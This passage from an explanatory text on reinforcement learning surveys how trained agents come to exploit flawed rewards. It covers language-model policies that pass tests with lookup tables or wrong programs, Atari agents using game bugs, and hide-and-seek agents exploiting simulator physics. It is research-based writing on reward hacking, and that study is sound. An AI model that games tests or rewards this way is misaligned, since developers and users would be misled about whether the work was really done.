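"Worse" in these theorems means lower reward, regardless of what the designers intended. Early commitment can lock a policy into an exploit when an honest solution would have scored higher, but it can also keep a policy on an honest solution when an exploit would have scored higher.

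### Vanishing gradients

The plain gradient avoids committing permanently to a worse action, but it can take a long time to reach the best one. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) proves that with exact gradients it reaches the best action, with an error that shrinks like 1/t after t iterations, but the constant multiplying 1/t can be enormous. Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, start a policy with 1 per cent on an action worth 1, 5 per cent on one worth 0.9 and 94 per cent on one worth 0.1. At first the score of the second-best action rises more than four times as fast as that of the best, because the policy chooses it more often. The policy moves towards the second-best action and needs over 7,000 iterations to move away from it.

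*Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) shows that a language model's gradient can be close to zero even without sampling error. It proves that the size of the expected gradient for a prompt is at most a constant times the 2/3 power of the reward's standard deviation. The constant depends on the length of the answers and on how sensitive the network is to its parameters. If nearly all of a model's answers to a prompt earn the same reward, the gradient is close to zero, even if that reward is poor. The same holds for PPO at the start of each round of updates.

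To separate this effect from a failure to explore, Razin and colleagues built classification tasks with so few possible answers that they could calculate the gradient exactly. They first trained each model to spread its probability over several labels per example. Then they rewarded a single label, which for some examples was not among those the model had learned. On these examples, reinforcement learning made little progress in a reasonable time, even though the exact gradient took every possible answer into account. Supervised fine-tuning on the rewarded label succeeded quickly.

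In a simplified linear model, reinforcement learning provably takes time at least on the order of 1/SD², where SD is the initial standard deviation of the reward, while supervised fine-tuning needs only on the order of ln(1/SD). If the reward is 0 or 1 and the initial probability of success is p, then SD² is p(1 − p). When success is rare, 1/SD² is therefore about 1/p, which agrees with the plain gradient's time in the two-behaviour model.

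The optimizer Adam does not fix the problem. It rescales the gradient of a whole batch, so these prompts still contribute little compared with the others. On a set of questions about stories, higher learning rates, more random sampling and a bonus for randomness all failed to raise the training reward above about 0.10. Adding a phase of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning raised it to 0.54. A shorter phase, with 1 per cent of the labelled examples and 40 per cent of the steps, reached 96 per cent of the full phase's result.

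The models in these experiments were small and the tasks did not involve exploits, but the theorem applies to any policy that almost always earns the same reward, including one with an entrenched exploit. Even if developers changed the reward so that honest answers earned more, a policy that almost never produced them would have a gradient near zero. GRPO's division by the standard deviation enlarges the update when a group contains an honest answer, but it does not help when a group contains none.

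### What two behaviours leave out

The growth equations omit PPO's clip and any KL penalty, which would pull the policy back towards its starting point. They also assume that the pass rate of honest attempts is constant, and this assumption can determine the outcome.

In the median exercise, lookup tables start at 0.1 per cent and correct programs at 25 per cent. If all honest attempts count as one behaviour with a fixed pass rate of 25 per cent, the lookup table has a reward advantage of 0.75 and takes over from any starting point. If correct and failing programs instead have separate scores, training can favour one over the other. Correct programs then receive the same reward as lookup tables and start out far more common. Under the plain gradient, the lookup table has fallen to about 0.02 per cent by the time failing programs are down to 1 per cent. The more easily the model can learn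 to write correct programs, the closer this second version is to the truth.

A real network lies somewhere between these cases because its behaviours share parameters. For this situation, Moya and colleagues derive a condition for the growth of q, the share of exploits among accepted answers. Under exact gradients, q grows when the sum of "hack bias" and "leakage" is positive. Hack bias is never negative and increases with q, since more common exploits contribute more to the gradient. Leakage is positive if the parameter changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour exploits over correct answers. With separate scores for correct answers, exploits and rejected answers, the condition reduces to q > ½, so a rare exploit becomes rarer relative to correct answers with the same reward. With shared parameters, enough leakage can make even a rare exploit grow.

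Some language models behave much like the simple model. Barzdukas and colleagues fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model to answer as either "Alice" or "Bob", each about half the time. Alice answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and Bob did the reverse. After reinforcement learning on A questions alone, the model almost always answered as Alice. Its accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 on A questions and fell from 0.40 to zero on B questions, although the questions were identical apart from their labels. The setup is artificial, since each behaviour is identifiable from its first words and is easy to reinforce as a unit.

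Exploits may not spread if they have little in common. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined GRPO training on coding tasks whose tests sometimes accepted wrong programs. In 12 to 14 per cent of the groups with at least one passing program, every passing program was wrong, so all the positive advantage went to errors. An exploratory analysis nevertheless found no growth in such errors. In the largest persistent source of them, all 55 programs confirmed as wrong were different. The growth equations assume that rewarding a sample makes similar samples more likely, and these errors may have been too varied for that.

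## Montezuma's Revenge and other Atari games where reward is rarely found

The growth equations apply only after training has sampled a rewarded behaviour. In a few games for the Atari 2600, a 1977 home console, early learning agents could play for years and hardly ever earn a reward. Researchers run these games in an emulator, the Arcade Learning Environment. The agent sees the screen, chooses a joystick action and receives changes in the score as its reward.

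Montezuma's Revenge became the best-known hard case. The player explores an underground pyramid, collects keys to open doors, and avoids traps and enemies. The first level has 24 rooms. According to *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026), a player has to visit at least 15 of them and collect three of the four keys to finish the level.

### The first key

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player scores nothing until they collect a key in the opening room. To reach it, they have to climb down a ladder, get down a rope, climb down a second ladder, jump over a skull and climb up a third ladder (Salimans and Chen, 2018, *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*).

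The probabilities of the five stages multiply, so if random moves completed each stage one time in ten, they would complete all five one time in 100,000. Salimans and Chen report that uniformly random actions in the actual game earn a reward about once every half a million steps. At the usual rate of one action every four frames, with 60 frames a second, that is a little over nine hours of play.

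A computer can simulate nine hours of play quickly. Suppose PPO plays 256 copies of the game at once and takes 128 steps in each before every update. A random policy would then find the key about once every 15 batches, so by the discovery formula PPO should easily find the first key. But a single success in 15 batches only slightly raises the probability of the actions that led to it, and most of those actions had nothing to do with the key. To reach each later reward, the agent must also complete another long sequence of actions after the first.

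### Early scores

*Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) collected average scores from earlier papers. Most of the agents below date from 2015 to 2018, so their scores don't show what agents can do now.

| Player | Method | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | Value-based | 0 | −286 |
| A3C | Policy gradient | 67 | −78 |
| Ape-X | Value-based | 2,500 | −1 |
| IMPALA | Policy gradient | 2,644 | −1 |
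| Average human | – | 4,753 | 6,464 |
| Human expert | – | 34,900 | 47,821 |

A value-based method such as DQN (deep Q-network) estimates how much reward each action will lead to, then usually takes the action with the highest estimate and sometimes a random one. None of the four agents finished the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, although some agents of this generation trained on up to 22 billion frames, or more than 11 years of continuous play.

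The failure was not specific to policy gradients, since DQN did worse than A3C on both games. Both methods use undirected exploration, adding randomness to their current behaviour without keeping track of where they have already been. PPO has the same weakness. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga et al., 2020; published in *Nature* in 2021) trained PPO to control a simulated robot arm that earned a reward only for putting an object on a particular shelf. PPO never received a reward in 20 runs of a billion frames each.

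Pitfall is a jungle game with only 32 treasures in 255 rooms and many hazards that cost a few points. Agents learned to stand still or pace near the start, which avoids the penalties. Walking into the water had the same effect in Island Navigation. Many methods also make the problem worse by clipping every reward to the range from −1 to 1, so a treasure worth thousands of points counts for no more than the loss of a single point.

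All these agents began with random networks and no knowledge of ladders, keys or skulls. A person recognises such things at once, and a pretrained language model has been trained on text about them. The figure of half a million steps is therefore weak evidence of how often a language model would sample a particular solution or exploit. The games are better evidence of what happens when that probability starts out tiny, and of which remedies help.

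### Bonuses for unfamiliar screens

One remedy gives the agent an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. In the example with five stages, an agent that has learned the first stage needs only about ten tries to complete the second and earn a bonus for it. It can therefore learn the stages one at a time instead of waiting for the one attempt in 100,000 that completes them all. The bonus cannot reward a screen that the agent never reaches, but it draws the agent towards the least familiar screens it has reached, so that its random moves start from there.

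A simple bonus is 1/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has visited a state. But Atari screens rarely repeat exactly, so almost every screen would count as new. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the pseudo-count, which replaces n with an estimate from a statistical model of the screens seen so far. Let ψ be the probability that the model gives to a screen, and ψ′ the probability that it would give after seeing that screen once more. The pseudo-count, as *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2022) sets it out, is

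N̂ = ψ(1 − ψ′) / (ψ′ − ψ)

If a screen makes up 1 of the 100 seen so far, a model that only counts screens gives ψ = 1/100 and ψ′ = 2/101, and the formula returns 1. For a screen that makes up 50 of the 100, it returns 50. The bonus is 1 for the rare screen and 0.14 for the common one. A model that generalises also gives some probability to screens that resemble earlier ones, so a familiar room is not treated as new just because an enemy has moved.

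With this bonus, DQN scored 3,705 on Montezuma's Revenge and A3C scored 1,127, according to the table in *Go-Explore*. Salimans and Chen credit the same work with a score of 6,600. Neither agent scored above zero on Pitfall.

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) measures novelty by prediction error instead of by counting. One neural network, whose random weights never change, converts each screen into a list of numbers. A second network learns to predict those numbers from the screens the agent visits, and its squared error is the bonus. The error is small on familiar screens, because the second network has trained on them, and large on new ones. The method (RND) averaged 11,347 on Montezuma's Revenge in the *Go-Explore* table and solved the first level in 10 per cent of runs. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan,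 2026) lists a lower score of 8,152. Both papers list a score of −3 for RND on Pitfall.

A bonus is itself a proxy, so an agent can earn it without making progress. Mhammedi and Cohan point out that RND can keep treating random images as new. The standard example is an agent that might watch television static forever. Ecoffet and colleagues noticed milder cases in Montezuma's Revenge, where agents detoured into dead ends and jumped often, apparently to reach positions reachable only in mid-air. The bonus can also fade too early. As *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) explains, the second network eventually predicts well everywhere, and the agent loses its reason to explore.

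Ecoffet and colleagues suggest two further reasons why bonuses fall short. The first, *detachment*, can occur when there are several places to explore. Suppose an agent starts between two mazes, explores half of one, and then wanders into the other. By the time it has finished the second maze, its network may have forgotten the way to the unexplored half of the first. The agent has also used up the bonuses along that path, so nothing leads it back.

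The second, *derailment*, happens on long routes that need precise actions. The randomness that helps an agent explore also makes it stray from the route. A policy that takes the right action 99 per cent of the time completes a sequence of 100 such actions in 37 per cent of attempts, and a sequence of 500 in fewer than one per cent.

The robot arm gives direct evidence of derailment in a policy-gradient method, which can sample a useful behaviour without making it common. Ecoffet and colleagues added a count-based bonus to PPO and trained it in 40 runs of 2 billion frames each, again without a single reward. In all 20 runs they examined, the arm had discovered how to close its gripper around the object. In 18 of these, it did so at most a tenth as often as it merely touched the object, even though the rarer behaviour earned a larger bonus.

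### Restarting along a demonstration

Salimans and Chen changed where each attempt begins, without changing the game's rewards. They recorded about 15 minutes of their own play, using a tool that let them rewind the game and correct mistakes. The agent first trained from a point near the end of this recording, then from progressively earlier points. To learn to reach the first key, for example, the agent would begin right in front of the key and need only one jump. Once it managed that, it would begin halfway up the last ladder, then in front of the skull, and so on back to the start of the room.

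The starting point moved back through the recording whenever at least 20 per cent of attempts matched or beat the recording's score from that point on. PPO trained the policy on ordinary game rewards, and after each restart the agent chose its own actions and did not have to imitate the recording. The data stayed on-policy, but they came from parts of the game that the policy could not yet reach on its own.

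A toy problem shows how much exploration the agent can save by working backwards from the reward. At each of N positions along a cliff, one action moves the agent forward and the other makes it fall. Only the far end gives a reward. Random play needs on the order of 2^N steps to find it. Working backwards, the agent learns one new position at a time and needs on the order of N² steps in total. For N = 20, that is a few hundred steps instead of about a million. In experiments with a standard policy-gradient method, Salimans and Chen found the same exponential and quadratic growth.

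In Montezuma's Revenge, the trained agent scored 74,500, slightly more than the 71,500 in the recording. Training took two weeks on 128 graphics processors, so the researchers could complete only one full run. The policy was fragile. Its average score fell to 10,000 under *sticky actions*, a test in which the emulator repeats the previous action a quarter of the time. The method worked much less well on Pitfall.

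### Searching without a demonstration

Go-Explore replaces the human recording with an automatic search. The search keeps an archive of places it has reached. To recognise a place, it shrinks the screen to 11 by 8 pixels with only a few shades of grey and treats all screens that look the same at this resolution as one *cell*. It then repeats four steps:

1. Choose a cell from the archive, with a preference for cells that it has seldom visited.
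2. Restore the emulator to the state saved for that cell.
3. Take random actions for 100 steps, repeating the previous action 95 per cent of the time.
4. Save any new cells, and update known cells if the new route scores more or reaches the same score sooner.

The archive prevents detachment, and restoring a saved state prevents derailment. The search needs no neural network and does not learn which actions are good. It changes the sampling by starting random play from the furthest points reached so far instead of the opening room.

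Restoring states also saves a lot of computation. *TopoExplore* (2026) contrasts it with replaying the stored actions, which uses up steps that could have gone to exploration. *Go-Explore* estimates that the runs that solved the first level, which took an average of 640 million frames, would have needed 33 billion with replay.

After 1.2 billion frames, 57 of 100 searches had solved the first level. Ecoffet and colleagues then trained a policy with PPO and restarts, using the routes as demonstrations. Training on a single route often failed to produce a good policy, but training on ten at once succeeded every time. The policies averaged 43,763 points under sticky actions. When the cells instead recorded game-specific *domain knowledge* (the player's position, room, level and keys), the average rose to 666,474, and the best run scored 18 million. In Pitfall, the search found no treasure without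 domain knowledge, and the policies averaged 59,494 with it.

The version of Go-Explore in *First return, then explore* chose its screen resolution automatically. Without domain knowledge, it scored 43,791 on Montezuma's Revenge and 6,954 on Pitfall. With domain knowledge, it scored 1,731,645 on Montezuma's Revenge, where the human record was about 1.2 million, and 102,571 on Pitfall.

Another version uses PPO to train a policy that travels back to a chosen cell, instead of restoring a saved state. The policy gets small rewards for reaching each cell on the way, and the agent explores from the chosen cell once it arrives. With domain knowledge, this version averaged 97,728 on Montezuma's Revenge and 20,093 on Pitfall. After arriving, the agent explored half the time with random actions and otherwise used the trained policy to head for further cells. At first the policy found no more new cells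 than random actions did, but over all of training it found about four times as many. PPO could therefore explore very effectively once the agent had a record of the cells it had visited and a target to aim for.

### The games in 2025 and 2026

Exploration bonuses alone still do poorly. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025), a new bonus based on learning progress reached a modest score on Montezuma's Revenge within 20 million steps, while RND needed 50 million. According to the paper, most methods of this kind fail to score at all in the game.

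Searches that restore saved states have made much more progress. Mhammedi and Cohan run 128 copies of a game in parallel. When a copy loses a life, it restarts from the state of the surviving copy with the highest score. Early in the game many copies have the same score, and the tie goes to the copy with the least familiar screen, as measured by RND's error. The search uses this error to choose where to continue, never as a reward for training a policy. Without this measure of novelty, the search did not finish the first level.

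PPO then learns from the discovered routes, again by working backwards. Without domain knowledge and with sticky actions throughout, the resulting policies averaged 196,312 on Montezuma's Revenge and 101,972 on Pitfall, whose maximum is about 112,000. The strongest bonus-based method in the comparison scored roughly 14,500 and 16,200, respectively. Training the policies took far more computation than exploring to find the routes.

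These results depend on being able to return to an earlier state, which is easy in an emulator but often impossible for a physical robot. Mhammedi and Cohan note that returning is also easy with a language model, because it only requires going back to an earlier point in the text.

### Bugs and shortcuts

Go-Explore also found a bug that players already knew as the "treasure room curse". Each level ends in a treasure room, where the player can collect gems worth 1,000 points each until the game moves on to the next level. After a particular sequence of actions, the game never moves on and the gems keep appearing. In 51 of the 57 searches that solved the first level without domain knowledge, the highest-scoring route used this bug.

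An agent has to get through most of the first level to reach this exploit. DQN and A3C never came close, for the same reason that they scored so little. This fits Yudkowsky's argument that a wider search reaches solutions nobody wanted. But this search explicitly keeps the highest-scoring route, which policy-gradient training does not do. Ecoffet and colleagues also removed the affected routes before they trained a policy, so their experiment does not show whether PPO would have settled on the bug. PPO would have had little trouble finding the bug, though, because the restarts would have placed the agent in or near the treasure room.

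When the search used domain knowledge, it favoured the highest level reached so far, and none of its best routes used the bug. These routes solved nine levels on average and scored 148,220. The searches without domain knowledge scored 57,439, despite running for twice as many frames. The bug was worth using mainly when a search could finish one level but rarely two.

Mhammedi and Cohan discovered another bug, which nobody had documented before. In the room with the torch, a player who carries a key can jump left from a rope and touch the platform where a skull patrols. The game takes the key and awards points. The key in the first room reappears after a while, so the player can fetch it and repeat this forever without leaving the level. To keep the search out of this loop, they wrote a detector that recognised the room and the jump, and treated any copy that scored this way as dead.

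The key reappears by design, since some levels require the player to use it more than once. Salimans and Chen did not know that it reappeared until their agent used it to take a different path from the one they had recorded. Some of the best policies in Mhammedi and Cohan's experiments move back and forth between the first room and the one next to it until the key returns, instead of collecting keys from distant rooms. Both experiments used PPO, so in each case policy-gradient training strengthened a solution that the researchers had not planned.

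The version of Go-Explore that uses PPO to travel between cells learned another shortcut. Losing a life does not reduce the score, and it returns the player to the room's entrance. The policy learned to sacrifice lives to get past hazards or to return to an entrance faster. It often reached the treasure room on its last life, where an unrelated emulator fault stops the player from advancing. Ecoffet and colleagues therefore ended each attempt at the first death. Unlike the treasure room curse, this shortcut could be discovered from the start, because even an agent that moves at random often loses lives.

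## OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents and the physics exploits they found

In the hide-and-seek game that Baker and colleagues built at OpenAI, each team trains against opponents that are also learning, so a good strategy on one side changes what earns reward on the other. An Atari game, by contrast, stays the same however well an agent learns to play it. The hide-and-seek agents received no novelty bonus and no demonstrations, but they still learned to build shelters and climb ramps, and they discovered several flaws in the simulated physics.

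### The game

The game runs in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. One to three hiders play against one to three seekers. The arena has three to nine movable boxes, two movable ramps, and walls and rooms whose layout changes from game to game. An agent can push itself in any horizontal direction, turn, grab the nearest object in front of it, and lock an object in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

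Each game lasts 240 time steps. The seekers cannot move during the first 96, while the hiders prepare, and nobody earns a reward in that time. In each of the remaining 144 steps, every hider gets +1 if all the hiders are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers get the opposite. An agent that goes outside an 18-metre square gets −10. No part of the reward depends directly on boxes or ramps.

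PPO trains a single policy that every agent uses, whatever its role. Through this *self-play*, opponents improve together and so stay at a similar level. The policy acts on what the agent itself can sense, but the value function takes in the state of the whole arena during training. Each training buffer holds 3.2 million time steps, or about 13,000 full rollouts. A behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 rollouts would, by the discovery formula, appear in 74 per cent of buffers that size.

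### Six stages

| Games played | Team | New strategy |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | Both | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| 25 million | Hiders | Build a shelter from boxes and walls, and lock the boxes |
| 100 million | Seekers | Move a ramp to the shelter and jump in |
| 110 million | Hiders | Drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there |
| 380 million | Seekers | Ride a box to the shelter and jump in |
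| 458 million | Hiders | Lock all the boxes before building the shelter |

The last figure comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, which puts the start of box riding slightly later, at almost 390 million games. The other figures come from Baker and colleagues. Baker told Inverse that the nearly 500 million games took no more than five days in total.

Baker and colleagues plotted only three training runs with different random seeds, too few to estimate how often a run would miss one of the later stages or how much the timing varies. In *SRL*, Mei, Fu and colleagues (2023) added some support for the result by reproducing the same solution with their own training software, up to five times as fast. They also solved a harder version of the game using more than 15,000 processor cores. Yi Wu worked on both *SRL* and the original experiment.

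### Box surfing

The designers expected ramp defence to be the last stage. Seekers need a ramp to get over a shelter wall, so the hiders had locked both ramps far from the shelter. But a locked ramp can still be climbed, and the seekers learned to drag a box to it, climb up, step onto the box and ride it to the shelter. OpenAI calls this *box surfing*.

This would not work in the real world, because someone who stands on a crate and pulls it forward also pushes it backward with their feet, and the two forces cancel. In the simulator, an agent moves because the program applies a force directly to its body, with no opposing reaction force, whether or not the agent is touching the ground. Grabbing an object binds the agent to it, so when an agent grabs the box it is standing on, the force that moves the agent also moves the box.

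Surfing appeared about 270 million games after ramp defence. One likely reason for the delay is that the steps before the ride earn no reward, and dragging a box to the edge of the arena can take a seeker away from the hiders. The timings do not show how much of the delay came before the first successful ride and how much came afterwards, as training made a rare behaviour common.

Unlike the test script in the median exercise, the reward here was accurate, since seekers were supposed to find hiders and surfing seekers did. In *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of surprising results in machine learning, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) therefore class box surfing as an exploit of the environment rather than the objective. They say the designers wanted strategies that a human player might try and that didn't rely on flaws in the physics. Baker was more welcoming, telling Quanta Magazine that the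 team did not expect box surfing to happen, "but it was exciting when it did."

### How an opponent changes the reward

Before the hiders built shelters, using a ramp did little to improve a seeker's score. Suppose a shelter keeps the hiders out of sight for all 144 steps unless a seeker climbs in. A seeker that only chases scores −144. A seeker that uses a ramp to get in after 44 steps and keeps a hider in view for the other 100 scores +56, which is 200 more. This difference is D in the growth equation, and it was close to zero until shelters existed. Seekers may well have climbed ramps by accident before then, but with D so small, training would not have made those climbs more common.

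In each stage, the agents also learn skills that they need in the next. Seekers that could already climb ramps had less to learn before they could surf. Salimans and Chen's restarts in Montezuma's Revenge had a similar effect but needed a recorded demonstration. In hide-and-seek, the opponents set the next task, which Baker and colleagues call an *autocurriculum*.

The opponent also affects whether an exploit lasts. When every answer to the median exercise is a lookup table, all the rewards are equal and training stops changing the policy. In hide-and-seek, whatever the seekers gain, the hiders lose. Once surfing is common, hiders score badly in most games, and those that happen to lock the nearby boxes do better than average. Hiders already locked boxes when they built shelters, so they could defend against surfing by locking more boxes and locking them earlier, without having to discover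 a new action.

The hiders' average reward kept falling even after they had learned this defence. Baker and colleagues thought this was probably because one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock every box. Teams of two locked 25 per cent more boxes than a single hider, and teams of three locked 36 per cent more, so surfing remained useful against small teams. The researchers also expected no seventh stage in this game, so the opponents would not necessarily keep correcting each other.

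### Exploits that opponents could not stop

Opponents can punish an exploit only if a counter-strategy exists and training samples it. Dharna and colleagues describe an early version of the game in which the arena had no boundary. Hiders learned to grab a movable wall and run away with it for ever, using it as a screen. The seekers could not overcome the hiders' head start, so the hiders always won. The designers stopped this by adding outer walls and the penalty for leaving the area. Packt Hub, summarising OpenAI's list of surprising behaviours, reports that without a penalty hiders learned to run endlessly with a box only "in rare cases".

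Hiders also found a way to remove the ramps. If they pushed a ramp into a corner at the right angle, the simulator let it pass through the outer wall, and the seekers could no longer reach it. This is a stronger defence than locking the ramp, and removing both ramps would also prevent box surfing, because seekers need a ramp to climb onto a box. In a simpler version of the game with one fixed room, Baker and colleagues penalised both teams for taking objects out of the arena. The penalty they describe for the main game applies only to agents leaving the arena.

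Seekers also had a ramp exploit: they could launch themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. Baker and colleagues describe no penalty for this or for box surfing, though the hiders partly countered surfing by locking the boxes.

A penalty can also change an exploit without removing it. In one variant of the game, seekers earn reward by collecting food, and hiders lose as much as the seekers gain. The researchers hoped the hiders would build a large fort around the food, and penalised them for standing close to the outer wall after the preparation phase. Instead, the hiders used that phase to push the motionless seekers into a corner and shut them in with boxes. Without the penalty, the hiders learned this trick twice as fast, and one hider stayed in the corner with the seekers. When the penalty applied throughout the game, learning took twice as long, but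 the hiders learned to push the seekers with a long box while staying near the centre. Yudkowsky's cauldron example predicts this kind of result.

Self-play can leave weaknesses that no training opponent has exploited. MIT Technology Review reports that Adam Gleave and colleagues trained simulated stick figures to play two-player games such as sumo wrestling, then trained new opponents specifically to beat them. The new opponents quickly found ways to do it. An exploit can therefore survive even when a counter to it exists, because the usual opponents have never sampled that counter.

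### Competition and novelty bonuses

Baker and colleagues also trained agents with a count-based bonus of 0.1/√n instead of an opponent. The researchers started all agents and objects in one quarter of the arena to give these agents more to explore.

When the state used for counting consisted only of the boxes' positions, the agents moved around a lot and pushed the boxes far. When it also included rotation and velocity, or everything that one to three agents could observe, they moved the boxes much less. This is probably because almost every state is new under the larger definitions, so nudging a box brings nearly as large a bonus as carrying it across the arena. The method divides each number into 30 ranges, so the two coordinates of one box have 900 combinations, and adding one angle and two components of velocity raises that to roughly 24 million. Random network distillation did only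 slightly better than counting when the agents used all their observations.

The bonus thus worked best when the researchers had chosen in advance what the agents should vary. Competition did not require that choice, although the designers still chose to put boxes and ramps in the arena. Distance moved is also a crude measure of useful behaviour. In its post about the experiment, OpenAI also compared the agents by eye and reported that those with a bonus moved objects around without apparent purpose, whereas the hide-and-seek agents built shelters.

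The agents' hide-and-seek skills did not transfer easily to new tasks. Baker and colleagues retrained the agents on five tasks and compared them with agents trained from scratch and agents pretrained with a count-based exploration bonus. The hide-and-seek agents did somewhat better on three tasks, but they learned to build a shelter around a cylinder slightly more slowly than the agents trained from scratch.

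### Batch size and varied arenas

With the default batch of 64,000 chunks, each ten time steps long, training took 132.3 million games and 34 hours to reach ramp defence, somewhat more than the 110 million games implied by the timings of the separate stages. A batch half as large needed about as many games but more time. With batches of 16,000 and 8,000, training did not reach ramp defence within the allotted number of games, though it might have with more.

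Noise is a more likely cause of this failure than a lack of lucky successes, since a small batch gives a less reliable estimate of which actions helped. The discovery formula alone does not explain the failure, because a given number of games should contain about the same number of lucky successes whatever the batch size. Another experiment by Baker and colleagues also suggests that noise matters. When they limited the value function to what the agent could see, training with the same amount of computation never got past ramp use. The value function does not choose actions, but it affects how accurately training assigns credit for them.

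The variety of the environment also affected how many stages appeared. With random walls, all six appeared even when the researchers fixed the number of boxes at seven, fixed their shapes and put only one agent on each team. Without walls, full-sized teams reached four stages and one-agent teams reached two. In two of the three set-ups with one-agent teams and no walls, the hiders ran away with boxes as movable shields instead of building shelters.

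Varied arenas may help because some make a rare strategy easy. If a game begins with a ramp near the hiders' shelter, a seeker needs far fewer correct moves to get inside. Walls also help more directly, because hiders can block a room's doors instead of building every side of a shelter. The experiment does not separate these two explanations.

Kamal, Niazi and Afzal (2023), in *Replication of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem*, made the early stages easier on purpose. Their agents could fly, so the researchers replaced the ramps with windows. They also rewarded hiders directly for blocking openings. Hiders that trained on four levels of increasing difficulty learned to shut themselves in. Hiders that started on the hardest level were still only running away after 3.3 million steps. Kamal and colleagues report that shelters appeared after 2.3 million steps,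 compared with 25 million in the original experiment, but the original figure counts games of 240 steps each rather than steps.

Baker and colleagues also tested a variant in which food appeared at changing places within a central square, and hiders could eat it only while out of sight. When the square's sides were one-sixth as long as the arena's, the hiders learned to build a fort around the whole square after 15 billion samples. At one-fifth, they needed 45 billion. At one-quarter, they built a small fort for themselves and ignored the food. If the eight available boxes could still have enclosed the larger square, competition did not lead the hiders to a solution that would have earned more reward.

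### Agents that already know about ramps

The original agents began with random networks. *AgentGarten* (Chi, Miao and colleagues, 2026) instead tested agents based on GPT-6 Astra, a pretrained OpenAI model, in a version with one hider and one seeker. These agents saw the arena as rendered images and moved by writing short Python programs. After each round of five games, they reviewed the games and wrote notes for the next round, so they improved through these notes instead of policy-gradient updates.

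The hiders built a shelter from panels by round 4, after at most 20 games, and the seekers used a ramp to cross a wall by round 10, after at most 50 games. In the original experiment, these strategies took 25 million and 100 million games, respectively. When one seeker's jump fell short, it moved the ramp closer to the wall and tried again.

Chi and colleagues caution that these numbers do not measure relative efficiency, because the agents had already learned what ramps and walls are for during pretraining. Their training data may also have included accounts of the 2019 experiment. Such knowledge makes the agents much more likely to sample ordinary tool use. It might help less with box surfing, because text about real boxes suggests that surfing would fail.

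## The Q*bert bug: evolutionary search compared with policy gradients

PPO produced the physics exploits in hide-and-seek, but researchers have described similar exploits by evolutionary algorithms since the 1990s. An evolutionary algorithm makes many slightly different versions of a solution, scores them, and builds the next generation from the best. In 2018, one such algorithm found a bug in the Atari game Q*bert that was worth nearly a million points, about 40 times the previous record for a learning agent. The experiment was not designed to test whether evolution reaches exploits that policy gradients miss, though the size of the increase suggests that it does.

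### Noise in the parameters

Evolution strategies are a family of evolutionary algorithms from the 1970s. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, used a very simple member of the family to train a network with about 1.7 million parameters. Each generation has four steps:

1. Make 798 copies of the current network and add different random noise to the parameters of each.
2. Let every copy play one complete game, always taking the action that it rates highest.
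3. Rank the copies by final score and keep the noise of the best 50.
4. Average these 50 sets of noise, with more weight for higher ranks, and add the result to the current network.

The copy ranked i-th by score gets a weight proportional to ln(50.5) − ln(i). The best copy therefore has 8.2 per cent of the total weight, regardless of its winning margin. If a single copy finds an exploit, the network moves about a twelfth of the way towards that copy's parameters. Once more than 50 copies (6.3 per cent of them) use an exploit that outscores everything else, all the selected copies use it.

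Policy-gradient methods randomize the actions rather than the network's parameters, and this randomness makes agents stray from long routes in Montezuma's Revenge. A network with perturbed parameters acts deterministically, so if it follows a long sequence of moves once, it will do so again under the same conditions.

*Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017) describes a second advantage of evolution strategies in long games. The policy gradient contains one random term for each action, so the variance of a simple estimate grows almost in proportion to the number of actions. An evolution strategy draws its noise once per game, however long the game lasts. Policy-gradient methods can reduce this variance by discounting later rewards or using a value function, but either can bias the estimate.

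Parameter noise can also fail to produce varied behaviour. Salimans and colleagues found that, with a standard Atari network, the perturbed copies in some games tended to take one action regardless of what was on the screen. The researchers had to change how the network normalises its inputs before the copies' behaviour varied enough to earn occasional rewards.

### The connection with REINFORCE

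REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, uses the same update as the median exercise, with or without a baseline. OpenAI's evolution strategy, which Salimans and colleagues introduced, applies the same formula to whole networks. Suppose it draws the parameters θ from a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ, and F(θ) is the score of a game played with them. Then

∇ₘ E[F(θ)] = E[ F(θ) · ∇ₘ log p(θ) ]

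For a normal distribution, log p(θ) is a constant minus |θ − m|²/(2σ²), so its gradient with respect to m is (θ − m)/σ². If ε is the noise in units of σ, then θ = m + σε and the gradient is simply ε/σ. The estimate from n copies is therefore

(1/(nσ)) · Σ F(m + σεᵢ) · εᵢ

The algorithm adds up the noise of all the copies, weighted by their scores. Chrabaszcz and colleagues give this derivation and point out that OpenAI's version uses ranks instead of raw scores. Their own algorithm keeps only the best 50 copies, so it does not follow the formula exactly.

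An evolution strategy can select a behaviour only after some copy has shown it, so it too has a sampling limit. In Salimans and colleagues' tests, it scored 0 on both Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall. But it is likely to produce different behaviours from a policy-gradient method. On a simulated humanoid, the evolution strategy sometimes learned to walk sideways or backwards. Salimans and colleagues never saw such gaits with TRPO, the policy-gradient method that preceded PPO.

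### Three runs of Q*bert

In Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes to change their colours while enemies give chase. Chrabaszcz and colleagues did three training runs on each of eight Atari games, and each run took 10 hours on 400 processors. They then tested each final network in 30 games, each starting with a random number of idle steps.

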